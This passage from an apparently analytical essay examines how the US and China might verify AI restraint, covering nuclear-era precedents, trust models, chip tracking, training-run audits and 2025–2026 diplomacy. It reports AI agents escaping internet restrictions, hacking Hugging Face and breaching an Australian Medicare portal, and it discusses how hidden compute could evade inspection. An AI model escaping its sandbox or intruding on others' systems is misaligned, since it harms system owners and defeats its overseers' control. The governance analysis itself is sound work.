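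From 1994 the laboratories worked together on fences, radiation detectors and computerized inventories for Russian nuclear material. In Ding's terms this was complex sharing, because a security system works only if the people at the site know how to run and repair it. Neither country shared its warhead designs, and Russia kept Americans out of its most sensitive plants. Some members of Congress complained that American money let Russia spend more of its own on weapons, and Russian security officials suspected the visitors of spying.

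Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less willing, which suggests that the grants helped, though the recipients may have had better prospects anyway. Western help also deserves less credit than it sometimes gets for Russia getting through the 1990s safely. Podvig points out that Russia brought home thousands of tactical weapons from other republics and Eastern Europe, apparently without incident and mostly before any Western assistance arrived.

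Most of the joint work on nuclear security ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. It had lasted two decades because Russia was poor and neither government was trying hard to outbuild the other. The laboratories' cooperation is therefore weak evidence about what the United States and China could do together during an AI race.

### What carries over to AI

There is little sign that any of this cooperation improved Soviet or Russian nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's major gain in the 1940s came from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from that episode that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. The Cold War cases are encouraging for carefully chosen joint work, but AI lacks several of the conditions that made them safe.

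Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI, as human feedback and tests for dangerous abilities show. RAND adds that studying the inner workings of neural networks to see whether they are safe has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. These would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND also applies the concern about Pakistan to China, which might respond to safety improvements by putting AI into weapons sooner, while it was still unreliable. Chinese researchers would probably soon discover most of these methods themselves, but RAND argues that even a few months' delay could matter.

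Software is also easier to copy than a lock. An engineer who learned how a PAL worked still had to build thousands of them and fit them to weapons, while a developer can use a published safety method within days, and nobody can take it back. Ding's distinction is still useful. A method simple enough to describe in a paper is like the early combination lock, while a safeguard built into one company's training process is more like the later locks, because the company can't explain it without revealing how it trains its models.

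In 1962 the US government owned the knowledge it was sharing. Today most of the relevant AI knowledge belongs to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have commercial reasons to keep it secret and may refuse to give it to a foreign competitor. But they can publish safety research without waiting for governments to hold a summit.

Because of these problems, RAND favors subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn something in return, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND was writing required some kind of incident reporting. The 1988 experiment was valuable because each side could measure something the other had only asserted, and RAND's cautious advice gives up much of that value.

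Some scholars doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. Common objections in the works that Hatz reviewed are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it changes faster than institutions can respond, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the atomic bomb's power was clear after Hiroshima. Others warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single historical case that can't be rerun.

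Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. One of the reviewed works contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If that reading is right, China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in its present disadvantage.

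The biological case may be closer to AI than the nuclear ones. In both fields, much of the knowledge is public, the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes, and a government can hide forbidden work inside an ordinary industry. These similarities are discouraging, but training a frontier model is probably harder to hide than a germ-weapons laboratory. Such a laboratory can fit in one building, while frontier training still takes a very large number of chips and a great deal of electricity.

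## How rivals can show restraint and check each other

A government willing to hold back in AI still has to judge whether its rival will do the same. It can rarely be certain, and how confident it needs to be depends on what it would lose by being wrong.

### Trust as a probability

In a trust dilemma, suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, mutual racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected value is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than two thirds. A state that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it prefers mutual restraint.

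If a state could find out early enough that its rival was racing, and so get a payoff of 1 instead of 0, it would need only 50 percent confidence that the rival would cooperate. Good intelligence therefore makes cooperation easier even if it doesn't change the rival's intentions.

With these payoffs, a promise of restraint may reveal little about a state's plans. A state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races too, so it would promise restraint just as an honest state would. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, nobody gained by lying, because the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did. Gary Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) tested a game like Aumann's and found that announcements still helped a good deal, though the players, unlike rival states, had no history of spying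 on each other.

### Steps that an exploiter would refuse

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues that a step builds trust if a state bent on exploitation would not take it. A large sacrifice isn't enough by itself. Suppose an exploiter has the payoffs above, except that it gets 5 from racing while its rival holds back. Winning the rival's trust raises the exploiter's payoff from 2 to 5, but an honest state's only from 2 to 4. The exploiter would therefore accept a larger loss than the honest state would to win that trust. A convincing step has to lower an exploiter's payoff by more than 3 and an honest state's by less than 2.

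Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks, while one that only wanted to defend itself could spare them. Skeptics could still reply that the Soviet economy was failing and the cuts saved money.

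A step toward restraint can build trust even if an exploiter could fake it. If a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is honest, and an honest rival would certainly take the step, then seeing the step raises that estimate to at least two thirds, provided an exploiter would take it no more than one time in three. That may not be enough to bring cooperation, because an honest rival could still race out of fear, so both sides usually have to send signals.

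In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, Sheng Zhonghua (2025), a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, describes a "second-order dilemma" in which the United States and China can both see the benefits of cooperation but distrust prevents it. Sheng recommends a standing dialogue that continues through other disputes and leads to larger agreements in small steps. Small steps limit the loss if the rival turns out to be an exploiter. But an exploiter can also take small steps, so they are weak evidence of its intentions unless they grow.

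Most public gestures about AI safety fail Kydd's test because insincere actors could easily make them too. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. According to an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion days earlier, and some observers linked the warning to the listing. Their suspicion may be unfair, but a company near the front would gain from a general pause whether or not it was worried about safety, so rivals could learn little from the call.

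A government would learn more if its rival accepted a cap on the computing power it uses for training, or let inspectors into its largest data centers. Either step would be much harder on a country that was secretly racing than on one that had already decided to go slowly. A promise is also more believable if breaking it would be unpopular at home. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Beijing might still doubt that public opinion would hold a president to a promise, because it saw Trump revoke Biden's AI order when he returned to office.

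### Measures against misreading a rival

A confidence-building measure lowers the chance of misreading a rival without limiting military forces. Most such measures require little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of good intentions, but they can stop a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania applied this approach to AI in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), recommending official and unofficial talks, exchanges on safety and testing, and better communication in a crisis. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposed a longer list of measures, including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles and weapons, modeled on the 1972 agreement to stop American and Soviet ships from harassing each other at sea. It also proposed markings for autonomous systems, areas off limits to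 them, and strict human control over nuclear launches. In 2023, a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, applied the same approach to general-purpose models, proposing shared incident reports and joint model testing.

| Measure | What the other side learns | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That a system failed, and roughly how | Embarrassment, and clues to a weakness | A government reports only what has already leaked |
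| Hotline | What the caller chooses to say | Very little | Nobody answers |
| Exchange of testing methods | How the other side looks for danger | Some methods also improve models | Each side shares only old methods |
| Joint tests | How one model behaves | Access to the model and the test questions | The developer submits a tamer version |
| Notice of large training runs | When a stronger model may arrive | A timetable for spies and saboteurs | Developers stay just under the limit |
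| Rules on human control | Official policy | Some speed in war | Nobody can inspect the command system |
| Unofficial expert dialogue | What the other side's specialists think | Time, and some political risk for participants | Officials take no notice |

Incident notification is most useful when an accident crosses borders. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Later that year, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A government could more easily hide an AI accident inside a laboratory, because it releases nothing that a neighboring country could detect. But if an AI agent breaks into other people's computers, the owners may notice. In 2026, OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity tied to its agents,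 according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

A warning also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Boris Yeltsin said afterward that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Hotlines, similarly, work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the US-Chinese incident line on AI that American officials planned in September 2026. That line will fail when the two governments most need it if either treats answering as optional.

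Governments could notify each other of large training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile launches. Training runs would be harder to report because they last weeks and have no agreed beginning, whereas a missile test lasts minutes and its start is easy to see. Developers also often improve a finished model with further training, so a government could truthfully report that no large run was under way while its best system was getting much better. Notice would also be dangerous if the governments had adopted the policy of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because each would learn when to strike the other.

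Joint tests would be much more informative for unreleased models than for public ones, which either government can test alone, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see inside a nuclear command system, so they probably couldn't verify a rule that keeps humans in control of it. The rule can still be useful without much trust, because each government has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch.

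#### Unofficial dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao. They first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for funding for verification research.

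These meetings are good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists worry about loss of control, which American officials cannot safely infer from government statements. They are weaker evidence about Chinese policy, because people who attend a meeting on catastrophic risk are likely to take it seriously already. As with Pugwash, the meetings' influence depends largely on whether leaders will listen to the participants. The scientists can also draft technical proposals before governments want them, which saves time if an accident suddenly makes governments want an agreement.

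### Finding the chips

States that don't trust each other can check each other's compliance with an agreement. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a good verification scheme shows one country that another is following the rules while protecting both countries' most important secrets. The initiative's main study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare essay that builds on its findings concludes that verification is possible but not trivial.

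Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four questions. Are there hidden data centers? Can the owners of known data centers account for everything those centers do? Did a developer produce its models the way it claims? Do those models have the properties the agreement requires? All four depend on advanced chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months.

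Inspectors would start by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to Chinese owners or small companies that a determined investigator could identify, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centers Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centers.

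New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data center. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider this more reliable than hunting for secret data centers. They also argue that export controls make tracking easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. But a registry would have large gaps unless China let inspectors into its own chip factories too.

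Investigators would search for missing chips by looking for the buildings that house them. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for analyzing satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. They caution that their detection threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government that disguised its site might hide 10,000 chips, and they cannot rule out 100,000, though that would be difficult.

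Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit it would break. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three of these limits, assuming that each H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and runs at 40 percent of that speed in practice.

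| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Satellites could help greatly to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations per training run, because a site small enough to escape detection would take years to exceed the limit, but they would be nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴. Cheating would also get easier over time. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same dangerous ability, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Better methods for training across distant sites would also let a cheat combine several small sites.

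### Checking what the chips did

The operator of a known data center can also break the rules, for example by training a forbidden model on machines that supposedly serve customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, its developer regularly saves the weights, together with the code and data for each interval. The chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. Inspectors later rerun the training for randomly chosen intervals on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results with the fingerprints.

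Suppose a developer divides its record of a training run into 100,000 intervals and fakes 1 percent of them. Inspectors who rerun 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake, using only 0.3 percent of the original computing power. But two runs of the same calculation on AI chips can differ slightly, so an honest result might not match its fingerprint exactly. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data made to fool such a check.

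Rerunning declared work cannot reveal work that the developer left out of its records, but inspectors could look for it by using power meters to estimate how much computing a data center did. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of the total, the owner would have to explain the rest. The owner might claim that its software was inefficient, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how much power each kind of job should take.

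Inspectors might instead tap the cables between chips, because chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate customers' questions. But a growing share of training consists of models generating answers for a computer to grade, and from outside this looks much like answering customers' questions.

Features built into the chips could give the most precise record, but they require each government to trust the other's hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied there was any backdoor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests an internationally approved chip design, with monitoring at the factories and a registry of every powerful chip, but replacing the chips already in use would take years.

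People are a simpler source of evidence. If 200 employees know about a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will report it that year. With 20 employees, the chance is 18 percent. This assumes that each person decides independently and can find somewhere safe to report, which may be badly wrong in an authoritarian state. The Soviet germ-weapons program had a huge staff, yet it ran for about 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected. Inspectors could also interview engineers and look for contradictions in their accounts, but loyal employees can agree on a story beforehand.

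#### What governments could use now

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Satellites, spies and whistleblowers need no help, inspections need access, and chip-based methods need an agreement about hardware. In general, the less help a method needs, the closer it is to being ready to use.

| Task | Ready now | Still needs work |
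|---|---|---|
| Find hidden data centers | Satellite images and intelligence, for large sites | Ways to find small or disguised sites |
| Follow new chips | Records and inspections at the few advanced factories | A complete registry, and access to Chinese factories |
| Count chips at a known site | Inspectors and cameras, if the host lets them in | Seals that a government cannot secretly open |
| Confirm that chips are off | Cutting the power and watching the site | Agreement on who may order it |
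| Check what running chips did | Interviews and whistleblowers | Reruns, power meters, cable taps and chip records that can withstand a determined cheat |

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the technical methods, and they outline a plausible way around every obstacle they identify. But they expect that a government could get around the devices on or next to chips until research progresses substantially. For now, the hardest rule to verify is one that lets chips keep running but forbids certain uses. Koopmanschap and Barten would switch off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify, an approach that is technically sound but expensive. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

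Even perfect verification shows only that a country followed the rule. Countries could obey an agreement to limit training runs while companies made dangerous progress by other means.

### How much openness is enough

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Let g be what a state gains by cheating if nobody finds out, L what it loses if its rival catches it, and d the chance of getting caught, with both measured against keeping the agreement. Cheating does not pay if dL is greater than (1 − d)g, which means that

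d > g/(g + L)

The exploiter described earlier gets 4 from keeping the agreement, 5 from cheating undetected, and 2 if the rival finds out and starts racing too. So g is 1, L is 2, and a one-third chance of detection is enough. Now suppose that secret cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage worth 24. Then g is 20, and the chance of detection must exceed about 91 percent. Fairly loose inspections can therefore satisfy someone who expects AI to advance in small steps, but they must be nearly perfect to satisfy someone who expects a sudden leap.

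Inspectors also have to detect a violation before it is complete. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) applies the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection tools to AI one by one. The agency plans around deadlines for detection, and aims to notice within a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium go missing. Monthly inspections would be far too slow for an AI limit that 10,000 chips can break in three days.

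Combining detection methods can greatly raise the chance of catching a cheat. Four independent methods that each catch half of all cheats would together catch 94 percent. But if each also raised a false alarm in 5 percent of honest cases, an honest country would face at least one false alarm 19 percent of the time. Governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms, because false ones could otherwise damage the trust the scheme is meant to build. The methods may also fail together, because a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and spies at once.

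More openness usually makes cheating easier to detect, but it also exposes more secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many agreements fail because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal weaknesses that the other side could attack. This fear is reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government.

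With the payoffs used here, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 4 to each, compared with 2 if both race, so each would accept inspections if the secrets it lost were worth no more than 2. An agreement is possible if inspections good enough to deter cheating reveal secrets worth only 1, but each side will refuse if they reveal secrets worth 3, even though both would gain if they could believe each other. Inspection methods that reveal less can therefore make an agreement possible even if the two governments want the same things as before.

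The most valuable AI secrets are model weights and training methods. Fingerprints and trusted computers protect them better than letting inspectors read the files would. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that some tools for checking chips could also give a government far-reaching control over how people use the chips. The paper suggests designs in which the owner sends evidence voluntarily and nobody can monitor the chips remotely. Those designs are safer for the owner, but they work only if the other side treats a refusal to send evidence as a sign of guilt.

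### What Beijing could have checked in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had already paused training for two weeks over the summer after its agents hacked the startup Hugging Face. After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and described the restart in a blog post on October 23.

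If the Chinese government had wanted to confirm the pause, satellites could have shown whether OpenAI's large data centers were running. But the pause let the company keep serving customers and training weaker models on the same chips, so a data center doing only permitted work would have looked much as it did the week before. The Chinese government also had no inspectors inside, no power meters and no way to check the company's records against its machines, and OpenAI itself decided which models counted as its "most capable".

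Spies would have had a better chance of finding out whether OpenAI had really paused, because many employees must have known that their work had stopped, and AI companies' computer security is weak enough for a foreign agency to read some of their messages. A false announcement would also have been risky for OpenAI, because its staff might have exposed it. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had signed a letter asking companies and governments to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said of the summer pause that it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a lab is sincere.

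Some outsiders did get access to OpenAI's internal systems. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities there. Their willingness to publish bad news about the company makes them more credible. But finding vulnerabilities is different from confirming that training had stopped, and Chinese officials have little reason to rely on American groups that need OpenAI's permission to inspect its systems.

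Even a confirmed pause would have revealed little about American intentions. OpenAI needed to fix the fault for its own sake. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it would judge that for itself. Its competitors did not have to stop. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

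Beijing could verify a pause by OpenAI with today's methods only if OpenAI named particular buildings, switched off their chips and let foreign observers watch. If 100,000 H100 chips rent for $2 an hour each, keeping them idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million. A company or government secretly racing would lose much more than the rent, so the pause might also pass Kydd's test. But OpenAI could not use those chips to serve customers during the pause, and the observers would learn where some of its most important machines were.

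## What the United States and China have agreed on since 2023

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have promised to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Nothing they have agreed so far would let either government verify a pause like OpenAI's. A government that planned to exploit the other could make these promises as easily as an honest one, so on Kydd's reasoning they are weak evidence of good intentions. The promises could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if officials put them into practice.

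### From San Francisco to Lima

Fudan University traces the official talks to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. The South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders would pledge not to use AI to control drones or nuclear warheads, but they agreed only that their governments would discuss the risks of AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to talk about AI. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese delegation included the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, inferred from the two lists that the Americans wanted a professional exchange about AI safety, while Beijing treated the meeting mainly as part of the wider relationship, much like talks on climate change. Afterward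 the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

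In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so the United States gave up nothing new, and the statement mattered mainly because it added China. It is still the two countries' clearest agreement on AI, because it covers a specific decision and neither government disputes the wording.

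### Busan and Beijing

The official talks on AI did not resume for well over a year after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30, 2025, mostly to settle a fight over tariffs and rare earths. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI as a possible area for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious disease.

Meanwhile, unofficial groups did more detailed work. A US-China group on the digital economy, whose meeting ended on the day of the Busan summit, agreed that AI creates systemic risks no single country can handle alone (National Committee on US-China Relations [NCUSCR], 2026). At another meeting two weeks later in Dubai, more than 30 participants worked on a scale for grading AI risks and used specific scenarios to compare what each side means by "loss of control" (Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University,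 2025).

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements. The agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

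### Two texts from Washington

The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place in New York in September 2026, during trade negotiations between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials had taken over from the diplomats and security staff who went to Geneva. It helps that trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention. But they are also bargaining over tariffs and chips, so either government could easily hold up AI safety work to win concessions elsewhere.

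Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. The American version is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages of both.

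| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Otherwise the two passages are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated them together. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which commits nobody to a decision. Neither explains how the channel will work.

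"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. If an official took "superintelligence" in the sense researchers usually give it, the dialogue would cover no system that exists today.

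The Chinese text also includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. This arrangement would be separate from the AI channel, so if a military AI system malfunctioned near Taiwan, an officer would need to know which one to use.

A Chinese official involved in the talks said the two governments had left specific problems for November because time had been very short, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US talk about in November's AI dialogue?").

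### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again.

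Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

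In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was Xi's own statement, and it covers civilian AI as much as weapons. The readout does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

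Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publish. There is a precedent from the May summit, after which the White House announced that both leaders had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out that Chinese statements did not affirm this. In September, however, China's own list of outcomes included a line saying Iran should keep its commitment not to develop a nuclear weapon. Beijing's silence therefore doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But Chinese officials have not publicly promised anything about military decisions beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, so nobody could accuse them of breaking such a promise.

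Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the first phrase, a warship's automatic guns could not fire at an incoming missile without a human decision, yet navies have used such guns for decades because people react too slowly. The second would allow that, but it might also allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets in a small clash. Human "involvement" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan the day before. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

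Reuters reported in February 2026 that neither the United States nor China had signed a non-binding declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Thirty-five other countries signed it at a conference on military AI in Spain.

There is no public sign that the dialogue due in November took place. On November 24, Abiri still described it in the Chinese magazine Caixin as scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have announced a session since. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised dialogue. Either way, they have not published answers to the questions they left for November.

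Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably dominate, because the two governments still have to finalize tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. George Chen, a consultant interviewed for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), expected both sides to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, since AI and chip controls are more contentious.

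### What an incident channel would have to settle

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

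If the agent had broken into a Chinese government portal instead, and the new channel had already existed, the two governments' published statements would not make clear whether Washington was obliged to call Beijing.

They would first have to define an incident. If the rule covered only serious damage, a breach like the one at Medicare would probably not qualify. But if it covered every unauthorized intrusion by an AI agent, officials might get so many reports that they stopped paying attention, since OpenAI alone had to notify more than 100 organizations in 2026. The two governments could reasonably agree to report any agent that enters a government system, a hospital network or a power grid without permission, however little damage it does. The grading scale that the experts discussed in Dubai could be a starting point.

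The deadline is hard to set because a government can only pass on what it knows. For Beijing to hear about a breach, OpenAI has to notice it and tell Washington, which then has to tell Beijing. If OpenAI takes three months to notice and report the breach, a rule that gives Washington 24 hours to pass it on achieves almost nothing. Each government would therefore need to make its own companies report quickly, and both would have to agree whether the deadline is counted from when an agent breaks in, when the company notices, or when it understands what happened.

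According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel, but a finance official is a poor choice to take an overnight call about an AI agent loose in a hospital network. Whoever takes the call must be able to reach the people defending the network and, on the other side, the company that can shut the agent down.

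A useful alert would tell the defenders where the agent is connecting from and how it got in. But if the agent had used an unknown flaw in common software, Washington would be giving Beijing a way into other systems that run it, including American ones, until the flaw was fixed. The governments could agree to share connection details immediately and the method of entry only after a fix is available.

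A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped in the actual case, because the victim was Australia. It would be odd for a rule to require the United States to tell China about American accidents before telling an ally, and worse for it to require telling China about a vulnerability in an ally's health system. American and Chinese AI agents can cause trouble in any country, so the two governments would need to decide who informs other countries.

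After an alert, the government that sent it should at least stop the agent, keep the records and answer questions, and the government that received it might agree not to retaliate in the meantime. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, adds that the two governments must agree on what happens when one of them fails to report. Neither government has said anything publicly about this.

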